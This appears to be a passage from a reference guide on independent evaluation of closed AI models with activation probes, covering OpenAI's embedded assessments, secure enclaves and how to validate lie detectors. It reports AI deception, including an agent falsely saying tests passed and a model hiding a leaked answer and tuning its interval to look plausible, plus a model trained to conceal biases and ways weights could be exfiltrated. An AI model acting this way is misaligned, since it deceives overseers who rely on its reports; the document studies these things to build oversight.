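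### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The company says assessors will receive some of the internal resources its researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

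In the table, "not given" means that the source has no figure. The sources are the assessment descriptions that Mowshowitz quotes, except for Transluce's, which is its own announcement.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR (alignment assessment) | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Monitor and debug training runs, and help with alignment | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Review OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
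| **Length** | Four months | Not given | Not given | Six weeks |
| **Staff** | Six | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| **Models** | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Not specified | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| **Activations** | Not mentioned | Implied by the analysis of "model internals" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though the terms include the raw chain of thought |
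| **Publication** | Two public reports | Findings published as the work progresses | Covered by OpenAI's general protocol on publication | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's September principles allow requests | OpenAI's September principles allow requests | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

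OpenAI may not have refused access to activations, even though they aren't mentioned. It promised Apollo the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which could include software that records activations. A team with a checkpoint and the source code to run it could also compute the activations itself. But "access to a checkpoint" can mean much less. METR's access includes "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means sending prompts and collecting the replies, without seeing any activations.

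Apollo's silence on the point is the most surprising, because in May Apollo Research and AVERI had argued that evaluators should get activations by default wherever a model might recognise tests or hide its abilities. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If Apollo can read only written reasoning, it can test that claim only for models that write down what they are thinking. A probe would be the obvious way to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

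Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, which is the access a lie-detection team would want. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for this work, which suggests that detection inside a company may first serve that company. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm can do excellent interpretability research this way, but the signatories of the September letter would probably not count it as an independent evaluation.

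#### Talking to employees

Evaluators' contact with staff is also limited. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

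These conversations are useful to someone building a probe. An engineer might mention that a model was fine-tuned last week, or that an internal team tried a deception probe and gave up on it. Evaluators who can speak only to people on a list could easily miss such facts. Being able to ask around also makes it much easier for evaluators to learn which internals the developer's staff used, which they need to know under an access-parity contract.

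#### What the visitors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects a reader's ability to judge those conclusions. Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

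Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction could matter more than any redaction, because outsiders know least about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public would learn nothing from a test of one. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. A serious finding would therefore reach people outside OpenAI's management even if the public report left it out.

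Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to set it up, but he sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September promise.

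### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly about its team's access. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed by what Chen saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

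Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, so their statements don't quite contradict each other, but they may disagree about whether the narrow slice is a first step or the whole assessment. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with either view. In it, OpenAI says that Apollo will work in two stages and promises "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first, without saying who selects the models or decides which data is relevant.

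The four claims that Apollo set out to assess show how much depends on the answer. They come from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which uses "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring it out.
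- Models have never attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning about it would be detected.

Access to one part of one model's training might be enough to test the first claim for that part. It would reveal little about internal use, which concerns what deployed agents did over months. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Before the dispute, Apollo had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

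The pilot has one strong protection, which is Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this right an essential part of the agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It lets an evaluator with too little access at least warn readers, rather than having to choose between publishing a weak report and leaving without explanation. In this case, the warning came early enough that OpenAI could still widen the access, and talks were continuing in early December.

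### Recommendations for a longer arrangement

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table lists the options they consider and the ones they recommend.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
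| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with access like that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events or unannounced | Ongoing work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
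| What terms apply? | Access rights, information handling, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if that fails |

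Continuous assessment is the recommendation that would change most for a lie-detection team, because further training can stop a probe working. A team that leaves after six weeks has results only for the versions it tested, and the company may be using a new one by the time the report appears. A permanent team could refit the probe to each important version and notice if it got worse. Where continuous work is not yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap.

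They also want a senior employee responsible for safety to be formally accountable for the developer's response, and the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, how, and later what progress it has made. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this matters because embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing new models.

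Apollo would build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. OpenAI uses similar language. Constantin reports that it defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and that the claim should come with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately.

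This approach suits lie detection well because it forces both sides to state what a detector is supposed to show. "Our model is honest" is too vague to test, but a team can work out which conversations, labels and activations it needs to test a claim such as "When asked after a coding task whether it did anything the user did not request, the model does not knowingly give a false answer." However, the developer writes the claims, and if it never makes one about honesty, a purely claim-based assessment gives evaluators no reason to test for it. Charnock and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also want evaluators to be able to look more widely for problems that nobody has thought of.

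### Training a probe on site

A visiting team that wants to test the coding claim above with its own probe could do much of the work before it arrives. It could write the conversations and follow-up questions and rehearse the whole procedure on an open-weight model, leaving only the fitting and testing to do at the company. The team would need permission to bring its own code and data. Transluce's terms allow it to use "some" of its own tools and evaluations, and a probe team should check that this covers conversations in which the evaluator has written the model's turns.

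The evaluators also need a way to record activations, because software that serves a model to users normally discards them right after using them. This requires either a checkpoint the evaluators can run in software that saves activations, or an engineer who can add recording to the company's system. Setting this up could easily take longer than fitting the probe, so it would be sensible for the agreement to say that a six-week visit begins only once recording works on the layers the evaluators choose.

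The recordings themselves are manageable. Take the 4,000 conversations and ten layers of the model request earlier in this reference, and assume that each layer's activations for a token are a list of 10,000 numbers, stored in two bytes each. If the team keeps one averaged list per layer for each reply, it needs

$$4{,}000 \times 10 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 800 \text{ MB}.$$

If it keeps the list for every token of a 200-token reply, the total is 160 GB. Either amount fits on an ordinary disk and would be easy to carry away, so a company may not want the data to leave its premises.

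#### Finding real lies

An embedded team could get better examples of lying than an outsider can invent. METR's access at OpenAI includes rollouts (full records of what a model did during training and evaluation tasks) and the records of the company's misalignment monitors. Some of these may contain naturally occurring false statements by the model about its own work, such as an agent telling the user that all the tests passed when the log shows that it never ran them.

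A false statement by the agent may still not be a lie, because the agent could have lost track of what it had done or misread an error message. The team would have to check whether the agent knew the statement was false, for instance by reading the raw chain of thought or by asking again in a neutral setting. Even a few dozen confirmed cases would be valuable for testing a probe, because they show the model lying without a researcher's prompt telling it to. But a team that relied on the chain of thought for its labels would end up with the lies that are easiest for a text judge to detect.

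The team should also test the probe on a model trained to lie, since detectors that catch prompted lies can fail on such models. The most relevant one would be a copy of the target model, which an outsider can train to lie only through the developer. The team would need to fine-tune the copy on site or have the company do it to the team's instructions. OpenAI's published list of what Apollo will receive does not mention fine-tuning. Checkpoints from different stages of training would also help the team see when the model began to give false answers, though the team might have to refit the probe for each checkpoint.

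#### Keeping the test independent

When evaluators work on the developer's devices, the company can easily keep the test conversations, and someone could accidentally add them to a training dataset. The EU Code's rule against storing them binds only its signatories, so an agreement with any other developer has to include such a rule. The evaluators could also hold back their final test conversations until the probe and threshold are fixed, then run them once and have the company delete the logs.

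The visitors also have to trust that the software is recording the right model's activations. Reading the source code and watching the run on site is better than receiving numbers by email, but the visitors still rely on the company's systems. Secure enclaves are one way to reduce that reliance.

#### Taking the result home

The team can report its result while leaving almost everything sensitive inside the developer's systems. It needs to publish the number of conversations, how it labelled them, the share of lies the probe caught, the false positive rate and the comparison with a text judge. It can give the layer as a fraction of the model's depth. None of this reveals the model's width, its weights or the probe's coefficients, so a company would have difficulty justifying a request to redact the share of lies caught as confidential.

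Terms like Transluce's would still block the whole result if the team had run the probe on an internal-only model. The team could also run the same test on a released model, but probe results don't carry over between models. A better clause would lift the ban when the company releases the model, or after a fixed period if it doesn't. A lie-detection team has particular reason to ask for such a clause, because the models it most needs to report on may be ones the public can't use.

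## Running the detector without moving the weights

An evaluator can use a closed model's activations without holding its weights or moving into the developer's offices. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the two sides agree whether the evaluator receives the activations or only the scores a probe computes from them. Because the developer controls the servers, the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the right model and leave the test conversations alone. A secure enclave reduces this need for trust because its hardware hides the contents even from the machine's operator.

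### A service that returns activations

The simplest arrangement is an interface like the one customers already use, except that it returns activations, the numbers computed inside the model, along with the text. The evaluator sends a complete conversation and specifies the layers and tokens at which to read activations. The developer's server runs the model on the conversation and sends back the activations at those points. The evaluator then fits and tests probes on its own computers, as it would with an open-weight model.

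Software for this already exists. *vLLM-Lens* describes a tool, built by the UK institute, that records activations inside vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. The tool reads the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates and passes on. Linear probes usually take these numbers as input. The same evaluation took about two minutes on Gemma 3 27B and four and a half minutes on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and had to be spread over four servers.

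Researchers can also get activations from open-weight models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which helped run the Aletheia's Quest contest, hosts these models for people who lack the hardware to run them. A researcher writes a short program with a library called nnsight, sends it to the service, and gets back the activations or whatever the program computed from them. The public has no equivalent for the leading closed models.

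This arrangement gives the evaluator more freedom than any other remote one. If a probe reacts to the topic of deception rather than to lying itself, the evaluator can fit another one to the same recordings without asking the developer for anything. But the developer sees every test conversation, and the evaluator can't check that the recordings came from the promised model. The recordings are also very large.

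### How much data leaves the servers

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers wide, which are the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. If each number takes two bytes, the activations for one token take

$$8{,}192 \times 2 = 16{,}384 \text{ bytes} \approx 16 \text{ KB per layer}, \qquad 80 \times 16{,}384 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB for all layers.}$$

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. A large evaluation might cover ten million tokens, for example 50,000 replies of 200 tokens each. Recording one layer's activations for every token produces about 164 GB, more than the weights. Recording only a four-byte probe score per token produces 40 MB, about 4,000 times less than the activations.

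A connection that can carry recorded activations can also carry the weights. An intruder in the service could disguise the weights as activations and send them out without the amount of traffic looking unusual.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close off this route by using hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave the networks that hold the weights. SL5 is the highest of five security levels from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, and is meant to withstand the most capable states. The standard is an early draft and is intended to let developers reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks, each inside a single building. These are different from the encrypted chips described below. The developer sets the cap according to the size of the model, so that stealing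 the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft.

The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap. Suppose a developer wants the theft of 140 GB to take at least a year. The cap is then 140 GB ÷ 365, or about 384 MB a day, with these results for the ten-million-token evaluation:

| What leaves | Volume | Time at 384 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all 80 layers | 13.1 TB | 94 years |
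| Activations at one layer | 164 GB | 14 months |
| Activations at one layer, averaged over each reply | 820 MB | 2 days |
| One score per token | 40 MB | 2.5 hours |
| One score per reply | 0.2 MB | 45 seconds |

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and call for other controls where it isn't. Token-by-token recordings of even one layer are too large to fit that assumption. The draft therefore advises developers to aggregate results before sending them out and to keep interpretability work inside the Weight Enclave, both of which favour returning the detector's scores rather than the recordings.

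Averaged activations are a workable compromise. At this model's width, transferring the averages for the probe study requested earlier would take under two days if nothing else were using the connection. An evaluator who needs activations only to train the detector could ask for them once and accept scores after that.

The draft also suggests removing the model's reasoning from its replies to save capacity. This would hurt lie detection, because the raw chain of thought is among the most useful evidence an outside evaluator can get. It would also save little, since text takes only about four bytes per token, the same as a score.

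At full SL5 security, an outside evaluator could not use a remote service, because the draft forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. The evaluator would have to work on site or give its test conversations to someone to carry in. Automated screening and human reviewers would first check incoming data for material designed to attack or manipulate the model. Conversations written to provoke lies could easily look like such material, and the developer's reviewers would read the test in advance.

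### A service that returns only scores

In a scores-only service, the evaluator uploads the probe's coefficients *w* and offset *b* and specifies which layer and tokens to read. The developer's server computes the score for each conversation and returns it. The upload is tiny because a linear probe on this model has 8,193 numbers.

The probe still has to be trained on this model's activations. The developer could export averaged activations for the training conversations, or the evaluator could send labelled conversations and have the developer's server fit the probe without the evaluator seeing any activations.

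Scores also reveal less about the model than activations do. Activations depend on the weights, and someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can sometimes work out facts about its design. A score reduces an activation's 8,192 numbers to one. However, an evaluator allowed to upload unlimited probes could reconstruct the activation from enough different scores for the same token, so the service has to limit the number of probes as well as the number of bytes.

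An evaluator that receives only the probe's scores can't investigate them. If a reply scores 0.93, an evaluator with the activations could check whether neighbouring layers agree, look for a simpler explanation such as roleplay, or fit a better probe after finding a flaw in the first. With the score alone, it can only reread the reply. It also can't easily spot the developer's mistakes, since a server that reads the wrong layer still returns plausible numbers between 0 and 1. Cooney and colleagues discovered the threshold error in the Apollo probe by comparing the released code with the published method. An outsider who had received only one final score per reply would probably have missed it.

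Asking for more scores helps a little. Five probes at each of ten layers give 50 scores per reply, or 10 MB for 50,000 replies. Some of the five could detect roleplay or talk about deception, which an evaluator might mistake for lying. But the evaluator has to think of these possibilities before the run.

*Auditor in a box* suggests a more flexible approach, replacing a human intermediary with a language model that both sides trust. The model examines both sides' private inputs in a sealed environment and reports only its conclusion. In a lie-detection study, the model could look through the activations behind a flagged reply, test several explanations and report which one fits best. But the evaluator would then depend on another model's judgement, and a free-text report is harder to check for leaked secrets than a list of scores.

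### How secure enclaves work

With both kinds of service, the developer could keep the test conversations and train a later model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets. The developer's main secret is the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced models of the time. Enclaves allow one machine to hold both the weights and the test conversations without either side being able to look inside.

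*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. A cloud company that owns the machine would find only encrypted data if it inspected that memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the temporary key.

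Encryption is of little use if the enclave runs the wrong program, so before sending any data, both sides check what is running. This is attestation, and it works as follows:

1. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes.
2. Each side works out what the hashes should be by building the same software from its public source code, or by relying on someone who has done so. This requires reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Otherwise the hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
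3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and checks that it appears in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave and nowhere else.
4. If everything matches, the two sides send in their data.

Attestation confirms only that an enclave is running the expected program, so the enclave would still pass if that program copied every prompt to the developer. Someone therefore has to read the code. But the developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to show how it grades the answers.

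Trask and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each side redact parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't leak the data, without learning what it computes. The same check would let an evaluator hide the details of a probe, because a probe uses only operations of this kind.

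### The Double Blind Evals pilot

Google announced the first use of this method on a leading company's closed model on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and the first outside evaluator was AVERI. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides.

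The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts. AVERI's came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm.
2. One side starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges. The pilot used a machine on Google Cloud with one Nvidia H100 processor and Intel's memory encryption.
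3. Both sides request the attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark, and write their code against those.
5. Each side uploads its code and data over an encrypted connection, then reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.
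7. The enclave shuts down.

The general design gives the evaluator only aggregate results, but in the actual test AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test, using private prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that in both tests Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. An evaluator studying lies should insist on being able to decrypt the responses, as AVERI did, because aggregate results alone would leave it with no responses to examine.

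The pilot showed that a developer and an outside evaluator would entrust real secrets to the same enclave, and that a commercial model can answer a private test inside it. The pilot tested only the model's outputs, and nobody recorded activations or ran a probe.

Trask and colleagues also acknowledge several weaknesses in the setup. Gemini uses some Google software components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict all of it to approved operations. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

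These weaknesses matter more because Google was both the cloud company in the pilot and the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. AVERI still had better protection than a promise not to keep logs, but it had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google could not see the prompts. The next test would be more convincing with an independent cloud company.

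#### The 2024 forerunner

An earlier pilot did use an outside cloud, Microsoft's, but involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic ran GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own, with five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio as test data. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

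With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the data, running the model and returning the results. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck. Someone planning a probe study in an enclave should therefore start with those, and can probably choose the hardware later.

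### Recording activations inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, would extend enclaves to a model's internals. It adds a standard interface through which an evaluator can request signals from inside the model, but not the weights, and a controlled exit that checks everything on its way out to limit how much anyone can extract. The design has three versions, which divide trust between the parties differently, so that a developer can pick the one it finds least objectionable. The proposal describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

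A very similar design has already run on a large open-weight model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, combined the UK institute's vLLM-Lens with an enclave. Pour Demain recorded activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and demonstrated controls on access and on outgoing data. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave and sells such services. The experiment shows that activations from a model of this size can be recorded in an enclave, but it did not involve a closed model or a developer with secrets to protect.

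With the recording software attached, GLM-5.1 ran about 33% slower inside the enclave than outside it, compared with the usual enclave slowdown of 5–7%. Most of the difference comes from sending instructions to the graphics processor (GPU), which does the model's arithmetic. Normally vLLM saves the sequence of instructions for producing one token and replays it with a single command. The recording software can't copy anything during a replay, so it turns this shortcut off. The main processor then has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token, each over an encrypted link.

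Turning off the shortcut slows processing considerably, even without an enclave. In one set of timings, the same job took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with recording on, and 2.17 seconds with recording on inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the shortcut only for the layers being recorded, which would suit a finished probe particularly well because it reads just one layer. Even at the slower speeds, computing time is unlikely to prevent a study of a few thousand conversations.

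#### A probe study in an enclave

In such a system, a study could go like this:

1. The evaluator writes one program that records activations, fits a probe, sets the threshold and scores the test conversations. It debugs the program on an open-weight model behind the same interface.
2. Both sides approve the program and a list of what may leave. The list might contain one score for each test reply, the text of flagged replies, the overall results and a hash of the weights.
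3. Both sides check the attestation report. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted conversations and labels.
4. The model processes the 3,000 labelled transcripts. The program averages the activations at ten layers, fits a probe to each layer and picks the layer that does best on transcripts it had set aside.
5. The program scores 1,000 ordinary replies and sets the threshold, a step that needs careful calibration.
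6. The program scores the test conversations, and the controlled exit checks the size and format of the results before sending them to the evaluator.
7. While the enclave is still running, the evaluator can submit a follow-up program, for example to steer the model on the flagged conversations. Both sides have to approve this one too.

The recordings never leave the enclave, so a cap on outgoing data hardly matters. The developer never sees the probe or the test conversations. The probe disappears when the enclave shuts down, unless the two sides agree to export it. The exported coefficients would take only about 32 KB but would reveal the model's width. The evaluator loses little by leaving the probe behind if the next version of the model needs a new one anyway.

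An evaluator using an enclave still has to anticipate what it will want to know, because each new program needs another round of approval. A visitor on site can follow up on a strange result the same afternoon. Agreeing in advance on a set of standard follow-up programs would save much of the time spent on approvals.

#### Why developers might build enclaves anyway

Developers have security reasons of their own to adopt this hardware. According to Irregular, an AI security company, the RAND report strongly recommends it, where available, for models that need either of the report's two highest levels of protection. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security needs most, and protecting weights, code and data with this kind of hardware came fourth in importance. A developer that already runs its models in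 enclaves to keep out spies would have much less to build for an outside evaluator.

Much less secure infrastructure for deeper access exists so far than could be built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports this gap, along with solid agreement among academics that such infrastructure can make deeper access possible.

### What both sides still have to trust

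An enclave still requires trust, but moves much of it from the developer to the chip maker. If the secrets built into the chips leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a false attestation report could look genuine. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because those layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one evaluator.

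Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several kinds, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from how the hardware behaves. Because the attestation report identifies the software version, users can refuse to send data to an enclave with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect them against unreported flaws.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the firm's audit of a WhatsApp feature that processes users' messages in enclaves. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that undermined the feature's privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The auditors warn that any input that attestation doesn't cover can give attackers a way in. In a probe study, if a settings file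 specified which layer to record and attestation didn't cover that file, someone could change the layer without changing the hash.

Reading the approved code doesn't rule out leaks either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They also note that commercial chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, so the machine's location matters. The evaluator bears the risk of tampering if the machine is in the developer's building, while the developer bears it anywhere else and has far more to lose. A data centre run by a third party seems the fairest choice, but a developer with a very valuable model may refuse.

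Better hardware could ease the disagreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, and an attempt to open the case would erase the secrets inside. The proposal is aimed at rival countries, but the same device could let a developer and an evaluator verify a test without trusting each other. Several technical problems remain, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

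### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, one benefit of attestation is that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. This holds only if the auditors have something to compare the weights with. The program in the enclave can hash the weights it has loaded, and matching hashes prove that two tests used the same model, but not that customers get that model. A developer could submit a carefully trained version for testing and deploy another, or update the public model a week later.

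The easiest way to check that the enclave and the public service run the same model is to send both the same prompts and compare the replies or, better, the token probabilities. This would expose a completely different model. It could miss a light fine-tune that changes behaviour only on subjects the prompts don't cover, and a hidden behaviour would probably work that way.

A stronger check is possible if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. Each public server could then include the hash of its weights in its attestation report, and anyone could compare it with the hash from the test. A developer that compresses the weights to save money would have to publish the compressed version's hash too, and the evaluator would have to test that version. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving models from enclaves, which would protect users' data,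 the model's weights and architecture, or both.

Cryptographic proofs could do the same without relying on a chip maker. The developer would first publish a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof for a given prompt and reply, which lets anyone check that the committed weights produced that reply but reveals nothing else about them. The proof could also cover a probe's score. Producing such proofs for a language model has usually taken far more computing than running the model, so a developer could hardly attach one to every reply. *Attestable Audits* notes that enclaves can offer similar guarantees, though the user has to trust the hardware.

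Spot checks would make the computation more manageable. An evaluator could collect ordinary replies from the public service through accounts the developer doesn't recognise, then choose a few dozen at random and ask for proofs. The developer would have to record the random choices the model made while writing each reply, because the proof has to reproduce them. If the developer couldn't predict which replies would be checked, it would risk being caught if it served customers a different model.

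None of these checks covers the rest of the product, which may include a hidden system prompt. Activations depend on the whole conversation, so a probe may give different scores with that prompt than without it. The evaluator should therefore ask for the prompt used for customers and run the test with it.

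## Judging a white-box result

Suppose an evaluator runs a probe on the right model, with the system prompt that customers get, and the probe flags 30 of 1,000 replies. Even if the run went perfectly, the result could be worthless, because a probe gives every reply a score whether or not it has learned to recognise lies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. To interpret the 30 flags, the evaluator has to know how often the probe is right on this model.

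### Finding lies with a known answer

The simplest way to get statements that are known to be lies is to ask the model about facts. The evaluator can keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then give it a reason to answer falsely, as in "Did you lie?". This works on both closed and open models, but it produces prompted lies about public facts, which are the easiest kind to detect.

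Developers sometimes find better examples. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Nobody had told the model to deceive, and its written reasoning shows that it did so knowingly.

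In this case, Anthropic also looked at the model's features, recognisable components that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds in activations. No worrying features were active during the careless search, but features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. A trustworthy lie detector should show a similar jump. An outside evaluator must ask the developer for cases like this, since they come from internal test and training records.

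Some lies are about what the model thinks, so nobody can establish the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used autoencoders to look for unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They changed things that ought to affect whether the model believed it was being tested, and checked whether their measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

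An evaluator could test a lie detector in the same way, by strengthening the model's incentive to lie in steps and checking that the scores rise. The researchers caution that a measure can move in the right direction and still be badly calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects it is being tested 20% of the time.

### Asking the developer for model organisms

The evaluator also needs results on a copy of the target model that has been trained to lie. If the target is closed, only the developer can make that copy or allow someone else to make it.

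Anthropic has done this for its own research. It trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score replies during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor tried to work out the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor that used an autoencoder to read the model's activations as text, but had no access to the training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

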